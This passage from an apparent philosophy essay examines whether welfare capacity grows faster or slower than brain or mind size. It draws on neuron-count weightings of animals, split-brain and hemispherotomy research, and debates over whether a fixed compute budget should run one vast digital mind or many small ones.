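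Carl Shulman used this exchange to compare three ways of weighting animals. He assumed that an insect has 100,000 neurons, a chicken 200 million and a cow 3 billion. He estimated there are probably hundreds of thousands of ants and termites for every farmed land animal, and the last column of the table uses 200,000 as an example.

| Weight by neurons | Insects equal to one chicken | Insects equal to one cow | Chickens equal to 200,000 insects |
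|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2,000 | 30,000 | 100 |
| Square root | about 45 | about 173 | about 4,500 |
| Logarithm (base 10) | about 1.7 | about 1.9 | about 120,000 |

People who proposed square-root or logarithmic weights usually wanted to give cows and pigs somewhat more weight than chickens. Shulman showed that these weights also suggest that farming matters mainly because of its effects on wild insects, a view their proponents didn't usually hold. Logarithmic weights are especially high for small animals. A nematode, a tiny worm with about 300 neurons, would count nearly a quarter as much as a human.

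Doubts about whether insects feel anything don't change the ranking. Shulman cited a small survey in which 7 of 13 experts put the probability that insects can suffer between 20 and 50 per cent. At 20 per cent, the 200,000 insects still count the same as 20 chickens on the linear weighting and about 900 on the square-root weighting. A single chicken would outweigh them only if the exponent were above about 1.4, or above about 1.6 if insects certainly suffer.

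If welfare capacity grows in proportion to neuron count, insects therefore still have more of it in total than farm animals do today, because they have more neurons in total. Proportional growth only makes large and small minds equal in total capacity when both get the same resources. If capacity grows more slowly than that, small minds have more in total even with the same resources.

*The Rebugnant Conclusion* (Sebo 2023) develops this into a general problem for utilitarianism. The name is a pun on Parfit's "repugnant conclusion", that a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller population of very happy people. In Sebo's version, a large enough population of mildly happy ants is better than a small population of flourishing humans. Sebo reaches this conclusion while assuming that larger brains tend to have a greater capacity for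 welfare, so it doesn't depend on size neutrality.

The problem gets worse when we aren't sure which beings can feel. Sebo calls this "Pascal's bugging", after a thought experiment in which a mugger promises a reward so large that even a tiny chance of it seems worth paying for. In one example, he compares a quintillion insects with a septillion microbes for each mammal. There are a million microbes for every insect, so the microbes take priority if each has more than a millionth of an insect's expected welfare.

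A fixed compute budget raises the same problem. Suppose it could run either a million minds of size 1 or one mind of size 1,000,000, and the exponent is 0.5. If the large mind were certain to be conscious, its capacity would be 1,000. If each small mind had only a 1 per cent chance of being conscious, their combined expected capacity would still be 10,000.

### Discomfort as evidence

One objection is that any theory with these implications must be wrong. Sebo replies that we would find them implausible even if they were correct, because of self-interest, prejudice against other species and difficulty in grasping large numbers. We could avoid the implications by rejecting hedonism, the total view or the duty to do as much good as possible, but he thinks it is better to accept the implications.

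Sebo also expects this conclusion to have less effect in practice than in theory, at least for now. We know much more about how to make human lives go well than about how to help ants, most of whose offspring die young. Human survival may also determine how many good lives there can be in the distant future. These considerations may not limit the conclusion's effect for long. Sebo thinks utilitarians might eventually fill space with artificial minds, whose enormous numbers could make up for a lower chance of consciousness or a smaller capacity for welfare.

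Rethink Priorities likewise warns against dismissing research just because it suggests that some animals can have about as much welfare as humans. Fischer adds that much lower estimates lead to equally uncomfortable trade-offs. Even if welfare capacity is proportional to neuron count, about 105,000 bees have as much as one human, and a few large hives can hold that many. Fischer would still save a person before the hives, but his reasons might be that many small harms don't always outweigh a large one, or that death is much worse for a human than for a bee. Someone can therefore choose the person without believing that bees feel almost nothing.

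Some theories on which welfare capacity grows slowly with size favour trillions of nematodes. The argument that discomfort with such a result can't refute a theory is a good defence of slow growth, but it isn't evidence for it. The same argument also defends theories of faster-than-proportional growth against the objection that they favour a utility monster.

### What the lists leave out

Trammell objects more directly to the low exponents. He thinks the Rethink Priorities project assumes that animals' welfare capacities differ only because of how intensely they feel, how fast their experience runs and how many experiences one brain has at once. This leaves out experience size, or how much a subject experiences at a time. Rethink Priorities reasons that humans have a greater *variety* of feelings than other animals, but that on hedonism "intensity does the work". Shriver similarly assumes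 that neuron counts can affect moral weight only by affecting intensity. If Trammell is right, a chicken could feel everything as intensely as a human and still have much less welfare at stake.

Counting the size of an experience as well as its intensity could reverse this result. If the published figure for chickens measures only intensity, and experience size is proportional to the number of neurons, then a human has about three times a chicken's intensity and 390 times its experience size. Trammell's summing rule multiplies the two, which gives a human nearly 1,200 times a chicken's capacity. The exponent rises from 0.19 to about 1.19, so capacity grows faster than the number of neurons. That would still be true if experience size grew more slowly than the number of neurons, as long as its exponent was above about 0.81. But nobody has measured how experience size varies between species.

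According to Trammell, Fischer doesn't accept that size matters in this way. Fischer thinks welfare capacity depends on which kinds of experience a subject can have and how intense they can be, so he expects each half of a split brain to keep nearly all of the original capacity. He also thinks large differences need justification, so he could reply that Trammell has described a way animals might differ but hasn't shown that they do. Trammell could answer that equal experience size is also an assumption, and a surprising one when comparing a human with a fly.

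## What happens to welfare when a mind is divided or joined

Comparing humans with chickens can't easily settle Trammell and Fischer's disagreement about experience size, because the two species' brains differ in many other ways. Dividing a brain is a more direct test, since the neurons stay the same and only the connections between them change. Welfare capacity grows more slowly than size if the two halves together have more of it than the original brain, and faster if they have less.

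### The ice bath

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, a bundle of about 200 million nerve fibres that connects the brain's two hemispheres. Trammell and Fischer both think that the operation turns one stream of experience into two, each containing sensations from only one side of the body. They disagree about how bad it would then be to put the body in an ice bath.

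According to Trammell, Fischer would say that putting someone with a split brain in an ice bath is about 1.98 times as bad as putting in someone with an intact brain. On Fischer's view, each hemisphere keeps about 99 per cent of the original capacity because it can still have nearly every kind of experience, so the two together have 1.98 times that capacity. The missing 1 per cent allows for sophisticated feelings that may need both hemispheres. Trammell's own estimate is about 0.99 times as bad. He thinks that each of the two new experiences is half as large and so contains half as much suffering, and that the total is slightly below 1 because the cut removes some sophisticated kinds of discomfort. Both figures are illustrative. Trammell and Fischer actually discussed burning, and Trammell assumed that Fischer would judge an ice bath in the same way.

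For the sake of argument, both accepted that burning all over is about twice as bad for an intact brain as burning on one side. If the same is true of cold, freezing only the left side of an intact person scores 0.5, where freezing all over scores 1. After the operation, the right hemisphere feels exactly the same cold on the left side, but Fischer's figure for it is 0.99, so the operation has made that cold nearly twice as bad. This would follow if an experience's welfare were the average of its parts instead of their sum. Fischer could also reply that an intact person's warm side offers some relief, which the right hemisphere lacks after the operation.

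If each hemisphere counts as a mind of half the original size, each estimate implies a scaling exponent.

| Capacity of each half (original = 1) | Total after division | Implied exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (Fischer, as Trammell reports) | 1.98 | about 0.01 |
| 0.71 | 1.41 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.495 (Trammell) | 0.99 | about 1.01 |
| 0.35 | 0.71 | 1.5 |

Trammell's estimate is therefore only slightly superlinear. If the same exponent held at every size, a mind a million times the size of a human's would have about 22 per cent more capacity than a million human-sized minds. A fixed overhead would explain the estimate equally well. If about 1 per cent of a human brain were machinery that every mind needs, whatever its size, dividing the brain would also reduce total capacity to 0.99 of its original value, but no mind could have more than about 1 per cent more capacity per unit of size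 than a human.

A severed hemisphere is also a poor model of a well-designed smaller mind, because it evolved to work with the other hemisphere. Some of what it loses may result from being poorly suited to working alone rather than from being smaller.

### Taking a brain apart

Trammell has a more general argument for superlinear growth, which he finds weaker than his reflections on experience but still compelling. A living brain can produce welfare and a rock can't. Whatever property explains this, a brain seems to have more of it when it works as an integrated whole. Cutting the brain in two breaks some of its functions and brings it closer to being a pile of neurons in a box. Trammell therefore finds it suspicious that the cut would create so much extra welfare out of nothing.

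Suppose the surgeon continues, rebuilding the human brain as several small animals' brains and then as even smaller ones. Even if the early divisions raise total capacity, the total must eventually collapse, because the loose neurons left at the end have no capacity. Trammell thinks it simpler to suppose that larger brains have more capacity per neuron, so that dividing them lowers the total.

Total welfare capacity could naturally rise and then collapse as a brain is divided into more minds, if each mind needs some minimum amount of machinery. Similarly, dividing a mansion into flats lets it house more families until the flats are too small to live in. Suppose a brain has 1,024 units, and each mind uses 32 units as overhead and has a capacity equal to the square root of the rest. The whole brain has a capacity of about 31. Dividing it into 2, 4, 8 and 16 minds raises the total to about 44,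 60, 78 and 91, but dividing it into 32 minds reduces the total to zero. In this example, a mind needs more than 32 units to have any capacity, but above 64 units, larger minds have less capacity per unit.

The heap of neurons also lacks a brain's organisation. Even a heap with as many neurons as an elephant has no capacity for welfare, because the neurons aren't organised. The example shows that welfare depends on organisation, which neither side denies, but it doesn't show how capacity grows among organised minds.

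Trammell's complaint about creating welfare out of nothing also applies to superlinear growth, because joining two brains would then create extra capacity from the same neurons. Only proportional growth makes cutting and joining neutral. Trammell can answer that integration adds something real, but this supports an argument for vast minds only if that addition keeps growing, relative to size, far beyond the scale of human minds.

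Macías, a forum writer who thinks that consciousness grows far faster than brain size, also claims that a human brain produces far more consciousness than anything else that could be made from 1.2 kilograms of biological matter. A threshold could explain this too. Suppose every brain needs 90 grams of overhead and each further gram adds one unit of consciousness. A 1,200-gram brain then has 1,110 units, while twelve 100-gram brains have only 120 in total. But a single 12-kilogram brain would have just 7 per cent more than ten 1,200-gram brains combined. Macías's claim is only about the best use of 1.2 kilograms, so even if it is true, it doesn't establish how much more consciousness a larger brain would have.

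Intuitions about division also conflict. In an essay on his site Reducing Suffering, Tomasik imagines a scientist who moves half of someone's brain into a dead body and helps both halves adapt. The two people would get two votes, and Tomasik suspects that most of us would give them more moral concern together than the original person, though perhaps not twice as much. That suggests that moral concern grows less than proportionally with brain size. But cutting a large painting into four doesn't seem to multiply its value by four. Neither case isolates welfare capacity, since people may care about the two patients as separate persons with separate futures, and paintings have no welfare.

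### Copying a mind by splitting its wires

In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) argues that two brains in exactly the same state have two experiences, not one. If they shared one experience, copying a brain in agony would add no pain to the world. The universe may also well be infinite, in which case every possible human brain state probably exists somewhere already, and nothing anyone did could cause new pain if identical brains shared an experience.

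Bostrom next imagines a computer made of copper wires, running a program that produces a conscious mind. An engineer divides every wire and component lengthwise with a thin sheet of insulation, then moves the two halves apart. The result is two computers running the same program, with two streams of experience. Bostrom thinks the second stream appears when the insulation goes in. Before that, current could flow around a blockage in one half by crossing to the other. Afterwards, the halves could respond independently to different inputs, so they are separate systems even while they do the same thing.

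Tomasik describes how someone could use this case to support proportional growth. If they think sliding in the insulation is too small a change to double the amount of experience, they could conclude that each half is worth half as much as the original. Tomasik himself leans towards Bostrom's view that the thickness of the wires matters little or not at all.

On Bostrom's view, each half of the copper supports as much experience as the whole did. This implies an exponent of zero only if size means the amount of metal. The original computer ran the program once and the two halves together run it twice, so computation and experience both double. The case therefore gives no reason to think that capacity grows more slowly than compute. It also gives no reason to think that capacity grows faster, because neither half runs a larger mind than the original did.

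Bostrom also considers what happens if the engineer insulates one component at a time. At first this produces no second experience, because a single logic gate is too simple to have one. As the separated stretches get longer, fragments of the experience begin to exist twice. If the insulation instead covers everything but lets signals through at random, Bostrom thinks there could be a fractional quantity of the whole experience, between one and two.

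Bostrom supports this with the example of a computer whose parts are unreliable but happen to work correctly throughout one run. Perfectly reliable parts would produce one mind, and parts that behaved purely at random would produce none. Since reliability varies smoothly between these extremes, he suggests that the quantity of experience does too, and that a system might produce 0.85 of a mind. Its pain would feel exactly the same as a whole mind's, but there would be less of it, just as there is less pain when one person has a headache than when two people do.

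This differs from Trammell's idea of size, because nothing is missing from the field of experience. It weakens the objection that, on Fischer's view, cutting a brain's connections suddenly creates welfare, since the quantity could rise gradually as the connections weaken. But the two hemispheres of a human brain aren't copies of each other. Bostrom himself points out that people suspect split-brain patients have two minds because the hemispheres seem to have *different* experiences.

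### Joining identical brains

Suppose engineers connect N identical brains to the same senses and muscles, so that they act as one. Carl Shulman guesses that the collective mind would have at least the same order of moral weight as the separate minds combined. On that view, its welfare capacity would be roughly N times that of one brain, or more.

An argument from an online discussion of animal welfare gives a lower number. N joined brains would send N times the usual signal to the muscles, so the body would overreact to every pinprick. The engineers could restore normal behaviour by reducing how strongly the brains feel a given stimulus or how strongly the body responds to a given feeling. If they reduced only the feeling, the joined brains would feel as much in total as one brain, and if they reduced only the response, the total would be N times as much. Splitting the reduction equally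 between the two gives √N, so a hundred joined brains would feel ten times as much as one.

The equal division is arbitrary, though. If we distinguish three stages between stimulus and action instead of two, and turn each down by the same factor, a hundred brains would feel about 5 times as much as one if two stages come before the feeling, or about 22 times as much if only one does. The argument also concerns ordinary stimuli, whereas welfare capacity depends on extremes. A mind could feel a normal amount of pain from a pinprick and still be capable of far worse pain than any single brain.

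If N joined brains had a total welfare capacity of 1 or √N times that of a single brain, growth would be sublinear, and if they had N times as much, it would be proportional. The total can exceed N only if the connection itself adds capacity. Identical brains that receive identical signals have no new information to exchange, so they seem unlikely to gain capacity this way. Brains with different knowledge or senses might gain more from being joined, but the gain would have to rise faster than N. The brains might also remain separate subjects however well they acted together, in which case there would be no large mind to assess.

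### What the operations show

Patients seem remarkably unaffected after surgeons cut the corpus callosum. According to *A little history goes a long way* (2020), this puzzle led the neuroscientist Roger Sperry to study what the fibres do. But careful tests reveal a division between the hemispheres. If the word "hot" appears on a patient's left and "dog" on the right, the patient reports seeing only "dog", because the left hemisphere usually controls speech and receives visual input only from the right. The left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, may draw a fire, but neither hemisphere combines the two words into "hot dog".

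In *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025) tested three patients whose corpus callosum had been completely cut and one who still had about a centimetre of it. In one task, the researchers touched a finger and asked the patient to indicate the same place on that hand or on the other. One patient with a complete cut got 26 out of 26 right on the same hand but 4 out of 30 on the other. The patient with the remaining centimetre got 10 out of 10 on each hand, and showed no sign of division in any other test.

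Integration may therefore have a threshold, with a small remnant integrating the brain nearly as well as the full bundle. If so, Fischer's near-doubling of capacity would come almost entirely from cutting the last centimetre, which makes Trammell's suspicion more pressing. But Trammell's picture, in which each cut brings the brain closer to a heap, also fits poorly, since cutting most of the fibres had no detectable lasting effect. The evidence comes from only one patient, whose brain had about six years to reorganise before the tests. Some earlier patients with similar remnants had problems when researchers tested them within months of surgery.

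Even a complete cut may not create two subjects. Another research group reported patients who could respond with either hand to things on either side, and argued that each patient still acted as one agent. Bekir and colleagues found no such unity and suggest that, in the other group's patients, one hemisphere may have been picking up cues from the other. *How to Live in the Moment* (2025) describes a dispute over whether the tests reveal divided experience or only divided access to information. *Hemispheric disparity theory* (2026), a speculative paper, argues that an ordinary mind only appears unified and has two overlaid experiences all along. On that view, cutting the fibres wouldn't increase the number of experiences, so it wouldn't double capacity on Fischer's way of counting.

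A more drastic operation, hemispherotomy, disconnects a damaged hemisphere from the other hemisphere, the senses and the muscles, but leaves it alive in the skull. Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (*Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, 2025) studied brain-wave recordings from 10 children before and after operations that isolated all or a large part of a hemisphere. While the children were awake, the isolated tissue produced slow waves like those of deep sleep, while recordings from the other side looked like wakefulness. Colombo and colleagues provisionally infer that the isolated tissue has reduced awareness or none.

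Brain scans are more ambiguous. In *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026) examined 26 people after hemispherotomy, looking for a network of regions that is most active when people daydream or remember. Its main connections were still present in the eight isolated hemispheres that were intact enough to study. In two patients also scanned before surgery, one network had become two, one in each hemisphere. Bauer and colleagues regard this network as necessary but not sufficient for consciousness. Colombo and colleagues note that such networks can also persist in comas and deep sleep, so the scans are weak evidence of a second subject.

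The isolated hemisphere has lost its links to the brainstem and thalamus, deep structures that help keep the cortex awake. After an ordinary split-brain operation, both hemispheres keep those links. This difference fits the idea of a fixed overhead, because half a cortex may support a subject with those links and none without them.

People can also do a lot with one connected hemisphere. In Bauer and colleagues' study, the 22 people with IQ scores had a median of 77 and a high of 102. Their epilepsy and earlier brain damage probably account for some of the low scores, so they don't show what a healthy brain would lose if it were halved. Fischer could cite the surviving abilities as support for his 0.99. But Trammell can accept that a single hemisphere has nearly all the abilities of a whole brain and still say that its experiences are half as large.

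These studies tested touch, sight, speech, intelligence and brain activity, but none measured welfare. Asking the patients how they felt wouldn't be enough to measure it. One of Bekir and colleagues' patients said she felt nothing in her left hand, though that hand could locate touches on itself perfectly. If a touch had hurt, her spoken pain rating might have missed the pain entirely.

The ordinary lives of split-brain patients are weak evidence against welfare capacity growing very steeply with size. If the exponent were 5, each hemisphere would have about 3 per cent of the original capacity, and we might expect patients to report remembering much stronger joys and pains from before surgery. But a hemisphere whose experience had shrunk might not notice the loss. An exponent slightly above 1 would be even harder to detect.

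### When subjects don't come in whole numbers

The discussion so far has treated a divided brain as having either one subject or two. Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025), in *When Counting Conscious Subjects*, argue that there may be no definite whole number of subjects. By a subject they mean a set of experiences that someone has together, such as the warmth and taste of a cup of tea. In a case they adapt from Roelofs, surgeons join two brains one connection at a time, the reverse of the slow separation of hemispheres in *On Moral Scaling Laws*. Schwitzgebel and Nelson think a sudden change from two subjects to one is implausible, because most theories base consciousness on processes that can be partly present or partly shared. Integrated information theory is an exception because its mathematics always gives a whole number of subjects, which they count against the theory.

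In another of their examples, an AI system in orbit controls 200 robots, each with its own processor. With enough of the right connections, the whole network is plausibly one subject, and with very few it is 201 subjects. Between these extremes, the number may be indeterminate. Saying there are 101 subjects would be misleading, because the network wouldn't resemble 101 separate people.

Any view that assigns welfare capacity to subjects and then adds it up has a problem if there is no fact about how many subjects there are. Unless capacity is proportional to size, the total depends on that number, as with Shiller's hundred virtual friends, so there may be no fact about which total is right.

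Overlapping minds raise the same problem. Schwitzgebel and Nelson imagine two alien brains that share a million experiences and differ only in that one sees a green dot and the other a red dot. They think this is plausibly one slightly disunified subject. If we counted two subjects and added up their welfare, we would count almost every pain twice, even though it occurred only once. Trammell's summing rule adds up the experiences themselves, which avoids the double counting and doesn't require us to count subjects.

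Tomasik likewise observes that weighting by brain size makes cases such as conjoined twins and ant colonies less puzzling. He adds that we don't have to adopt this weighting, because we could accept fractional numbers of individuals and give each whole individual equal weight. Two partly joined brains might then count as one and a half subjects, with one and a half times the capacity of a single mind, and each connection that brought them closer to being one subject would reduce the total.

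## Which premises favour a few vast minds when compute is fixed

If the number of subjects in a partly joined system can be indeterminate, anyone who wants to use all their compute for one vast mind must first show that the result would be one mind, and not many small ones sharing a machine. The full argument needs seven premises:

1. The vast system is one subject.
2. Some property of minds, such as the number of interactions between their parts, grows faster than their size.
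3. Welfare capacity rises with that property, steeply enough to grow faster than size too.
4. This growth continues far beyond human size.
5. Joining the parts into one mind doesn't cost more than it adds.
6. The vast mind uses its capacity for good states, at least about as fully as small minds would.
7. A population's value is the sum of its members' welfare.

The table shows how far each of the earlier arguments supports the first four.

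| Argument | One subject | Superlinear property | Welfare capacity tracks it | Growth continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super-beneficiaries | Assumes | Assumes | Assumes | Assumes |
| Summing larger experiences | Assumes | Assumes | Supplies | Assumes |
| Interactions between parts | Assumes | Supplies, if connections get denser | Assumes | Assumes |
| Overlapping subsystems | Rejects | Supplies, if large minds can lose more parts | Assumes | Assumes |
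| Integrated information theory | Supplies, if the whole has the highest φ | Supplies, for suitable hardware | Assumes | Supplies, for the upper limits |
| Higher goods | Assumes | Supplies, on some ways of scoring plans | Supplies, on objective list theories | Assumes |
| Taking a brain apart | Assumes | Supplies, weakly | Supplies | Assumes |

We can't complete the argument by combining premises from different rows. Integrated information theory describes how Φ could grow, and Trammell's summing rule links welfare capacity to experience size, but nobody has shown that experience size grows with Φ. The Global Priorities Institute's research agenda leaves open how the intensity and the amount of an experience each affect its value.

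The earlier arguments have little bearing on the other three premises. The designers Shulman and Bostrom describe could keep a mind near the top of its range, which would help support the sixth premise, but they could do the same for small minds.

The choice between a few vast minds and many small ones also arises only when compute is scarce. Shiller expects demand to limit the number of digital minds before compute does, at least until 2050. In that case, someone could often build a large mind without giving up any small ones. The limit on compute would matter more to a civilisation that was already using nearly all its resources.

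### What integration costs

If *n* in W(n) is measured in compute, it already includes the compute needed to join a mind's parts. But in most of the arguments, size is the number of parts. Suppose capacity grows as the number of parts to the power *a*, and the compute they need grows as that number to the power *b*. Capacity then grows as compute to the power *a*/*b*, so vast minds have more capacity per unit of compute only if *a* is greater than *b*.

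Suppose welfare capacity depends on interactions between pairs of parts. A mind of 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs, while ten minds of 100 parts have 49,500 in total, so the large mind seems to have about ten times the capacity with the same number of parts. But if each interaction takes one unit of compute, the large mind also uses about ten times the compute. That compute could instead run about 101 minds of 100 parts, with the same total number of interactions, so the large mind has no advantage when compute is fixed. In this example, *a* and *b* are both 2.

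Groups of more than two parts would restore the advantage of vast minds if they required no extra compute. A mind of 1,000 parts has about 166 million groups of three. If capacity were proportional to the number of these groups, but the mind had to compute only the interactions between pairs, capacity would grow as compute to the power 1.5. If each three-way interaction needed its own computation, capacity would grow only in proportion to compute.

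The argument is therefore strongest if value lies in something a mind has without computing it, such as overlapping subsystems or the relations that make the limits on Φ so high. But if a combination of parts makes no difference to anything the mind computes, it is hard to see how that combination could make the mind happier. Supporters of integrated information theory can reject this objection, because they think consciousness depends on physical causes and effects, not on computation.

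Joining parts also takes wire. If a machine's parts fill a three-dimensional space at a fixed density, its width grows as the cube root of their number. If each part is wired to one other part chosen at random, the total length of wire grows as the number of parts to the power 4/3. If wire were the main limit on what could be built, welfare capacity would have to grow faster than this 4/3 power to favour vast minds. A designer could save wire by connecting mostly neighbouring parts, but then distant regions might be too weakly linked to form one subject. Similarly, white matter, which contains the brain's long-distance wiring, takes up a larger share of the brain in large mammals than in small ones.

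Signals also take longer to cross a larger mind. A mind with a million times as many parts would be 100 times as wide, so a signal would take 100 times as long to cross it. If each moment of unified experience requires signals to cross the whole mind, and this sets the pace of minds of both sizes, the vast mind would have one moment of experience for every hundred that a small mind has. With a scaling exponent of 1.2, the vast mind would have about 16 times as much capacity for welfare per unit of hardware at any moment, but only about a sixth as much over a year.

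This objection assumes that subjective time is what counts. The Global Priorities Institute also leaves open whether a pleasure's length depends on clock time or on how long it seems. If it depends on clock time, a mind loses no welfare by running slowly.

### When copies count for less

Vast minds could also be a better use of compute even if welfare capacity doesn't grow superlinearly with size. The easiest way to make a million small minds is probably to find the best design and copy it, and a million copies of one experience may not be a million times as valuable as the original.

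The most extreme version of this idea is what Bostrom calls Unification, the view that brains in exactly the same state share a single experience. A million identical small minds would have only as much welfare as one. With a scaling exponent of 0.5, a single vast mind built from the same compute would have 1,000 times as much welfare capacity as all of them together.

Bostrom objects that, under Unification, copying a brain in agony would add no pain. He also argues that Unification would undermine science. In an infinite universe, some observers measure the radiation left over from the Big Bang at 2.7 kelvins, and others mistakenly measure it at 3.1. Our reading of 2.7 is good evidence because, if it is correct, far more observers get that reading than any other. But if identical experiences counted only once, there would presumably be about as many distinct experiences of reading 3.1 as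 of reading 2.7, whatever the true temperature, so our reading would be very weak evidence.

Even if Unification were true, its effect would be easy to avoid. In his replies to comments on *The Saturation View*, MacAskill points out that a slightly different shade on a background object would make an experience new and give it its full value. Twenty background objects, each either red or blue, would be enough to make over a million small minds distinct.

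*The Saturation View* (2026), MacAskill's draft paper for the research organisation Forethought, proposes a discount that also applies to near-copies. He pictures the possible kinds of experience as points on a colour wheel, with similar kinds close together. Each good experience adds light at its own point and nearby, in proportion to its welfare, but the brighter an area already is, the less more light brightens it. The value of a world is the total brightness of the wheel, minus a similar total for bad experiences. Two copies of a happy mind are worth almost twice as much as one, and the discount becomes severe only for enormous numbers of copies.

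This discount favours vast minds less than we might expect, because brightness depends on how much welfare an area contains, regardless of how many minds it comes from. A vast mind with a million units of welfare, all from one kind of experience, would saturate its area much as a million copies would. To do better than the copies, it would need more varied experiences or ones that light a wider area.

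MacAskill suggests that very good experiences may come in a much wider variety of kinds than barely good ones. Some kinds, such as creative insight, may have no barely good forms. If the smallest minds could feel only faint contentment, no number of them could equal the value of a large population of richer minds. But a small mind might be capable of intense pleasure. Even if it weren't, we would only have a reason to make minds large enough for the best kinds of experience.

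A rule that discounts by the number of copies favours vast minds more. Suppose the second copy of a mind is worth half as much as the original, the third a third as much, and so on. A million copies are then worth only about 14 originals, and a vast mind with the same compute is worth more at any exponent above about 0.2. But if the builder instead makes a thousand copies of each of a thousand designs, they are worth about 7,500 originals, while the vast mind is worth 1,000 at an exponent of 0.5. The discount therefore favours the vast mind only if small minds are too simple to come in many kinds.

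Valuing variety can also count against a single giant mind. MacAskill thinks that each kind of life or experience should contribute only a tiny share of the value a world could have, so a nearly perfect world might need trillions of trillions of kinds. If we should count kinds of lives, a single giant mind would achieve almost none of that value, however happy it was, but if we should count kinds of experiences, it could have a huge variety by itself. MacAskill leans towards counting experiences, because counting lives would favour people with unusual lives over worse-off people with ordinary ones.

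Elliott Thornley objects that replacing identical excellent lives with varied but slightly worse ones harms some people and benefits nobody. MacAskill replies that most of us would want a very long life to contain many different joys rather than our best moment repeated forever, even if we could never get bored. This reply is less persuasive if different people's lives shouldn't be treated like parts of one life.

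The discount is hardest to accept for suffering. If copies of a bad experience also count for less, once a world contains enough of one kind of torture, adding a trillion more copies of it makes the world hardly any worse. MacAskill considers his view's treatment of very bad worlds the strongest argument against it. Someone could apply the discount only to good experiences, but then there would be a limit to how good a world could be and none to how bad.

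Friendship gives another reason to divide the compute budget. A reader of MacAskill's replies suggested that a relationship with a clone of yourself would be less valuable than one with somebody different, in which case the best thing to copy might be a whole community. If welfare capacity grows as size to the power of 1.1, dividing one mind into two of half the size reduces total capacity by about 7 per cent. With an exponent of 1.5, the loss is about 29 per cent. If friendship raised each mind's welfare by 10 per cent, the two friends would have more total welfare than the single mind at 1.1 but not at 1.5.

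### Other ways of adding up welfare

An exponent above 1 favours vast minds on the total view. Other views about how to value a population imply different thresholds. The table assumes that minds use all their capacity for good states.

| View | What matters | A vast mind is better if the exponent is |
|---|---|---|
| Total | The sum of welfare | Above 1 |
| Prioritarian, using square roots | The sum of the square roots of each mind's welfare | Above 2 |
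| Average, with nobody else in existence | Welfare per mind | Above 0 |
| Person-affecting, when a mind already exists and could grow | The welfare of existing minds | Above 0 |

Prioritarians think that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. One way to model this is to take the square root of each mind's welfare before adding. If welfare scales with size to the power of 1.5, a mind of size 1,000,000 has a billion units of welfare but a prioritarian value of only about 32,000. A million minds of size 1 have a million units of welfare and a prioritarian value of a million. Prioritarians should therefore be much less enthusiastic about vast minds. They should also fear them more, because they think each further unit of misery matters more than the last, which makes misery worse when it is concentrated in one mind.

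Whether the average view favours vast minds depends on how well off existing minds are. If there are no existing minds, it favours a vast mind even when capacity grows very slowly with size. With an exponent of 0.5, for example, a mind of size 1,000,000 has 1,000 units of welfare, while a million small minds have one each. But adding minds to a very large population raises its average roughly in proportion to how far their total welfare exceeds what they would have at the existing average. If the existing average is 0.5, the small minds are better, because they exceed it by 500,000 units in total and the vast mind by only about 1,000. If the existing average is 2, the vast mind is better, because it raises the average and the small minds lower it.

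The existing population is probably large enough to affect which option the average view favours. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) estimates a background population of about 6.6 billion billion mammals. If each mammal counts in proportion to the neurons in its cortex, the total is still equal to about 2.3 million billion humans. An advocate of the average view therefore needs to know how well these animals' lives go before choosing between one vast mind and many small ones.

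Egalitarians, who think inequality is bad in itself, have no objection to a vast mind that exists alone, but they would object to the inequality if it shared the world with humans. If welfare capacity scales with compute to the power of 1.5, a mind with a million times the compute of a human-sized mind could have a billion times a human's welfare. Using the same compute for a million human-sized minds would create no such gap.

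Person-affecting views give us reason to make people happier but not to create new people who would be happy, so they give no reason to create either a vast mind or a million small ones. But if a digital mind already exists, expanding it benefits someone, while using the same compute to make new minds doesn't. Shulman and Bostrom similarly argue that running an existing mind faster gives it more life. In either case, the mind must still be the same individual afterwards, which is doubtful if it grows a millionfold.

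Shulman and Bostrom point out that people with different views could accept a compromise. If super-beneficiaries got 99.99 per cent of all resources and humans got the rest, the result would be about 99.99 per cent as good on the total view as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Humans might find it over 90 per cent as desirable as keeping everything themselves, because digital minds could make the world so rich. The compromise would still sacrifice little if capacity were superlinear in compute. At an exponent of 1.5, a vast mind that gave up 0.01 per cent of its compute would lose only about 0.015 per cent of its capacity.

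### Uncertainty and the two-envelopes problem

Anyone choosing between vast and small minds will be unsure of the scaling exponent. If they give each possible exponent a probability and compare expected values, the answer will depend on the unit of measurement, as it did in the comparison of humans with chickens.

Suppose a compute budget can run either one mind of size 1,000 or 1,000 minds of size 1. Suppose also that we are 90 per cent confident that all minds have the same welfare capacity, and think there is a 10 per cent chance that capacity grows with the square of size.

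| Unit | Expected value of the large mind | Expected value of the small minds |
|---|---|---|
| One small mind is worth 1 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1,000,000 = about 100,001 | 1,000 |
| The large mind is worth 1 | 1 | 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 0.001 = about 900 |

The large mind is about 100 times as good as the alternative if we use a small mind's value as the unit, but the small minds are about 900 times as good if we use the large mind's value. Both calculations use the same probabilities and the same two theories. The results differ because, if growth is quadratic, fixing the small mind's value makes the stakes enormous, while fixing the large mind's value makes the small minds almost worthless.

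This resembles a puzzle about two envelopes, one of which contains twice as much money as the other. Whichever envelope you hold, the other seems equally likely to contain half as much or twice as much, which is 1.25 times as much on average. That seems to be a reason to switch, but after switching you could use the same reasoning to switch back.

In *Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty*, an essay on his site Reducing Suffering, Tomasik argues that the problem has a solution if the uncertainty is purely factual. Suppose we value a certain kind of brain activity and know that a human has one unit of it. If two elephants together have either half a unit or two units, with equal probability, their expected value is 1.25 units and we should favour them over the human. We can't reverse this by measuring in elephants, because we are unsure how much of the activity an elephant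 has.

But if we know all the facts and are unsure how much to *care* about brain size, Tomasik thinks there is no correct unit for comparing the moral theories. Multiplying all of a theory's values by 1,000 doesn't change how it ranks the options, the relative sizes of the differences between them, or what it recommends. We could therefore make either theory dominate by choosing a large enough multiplier.

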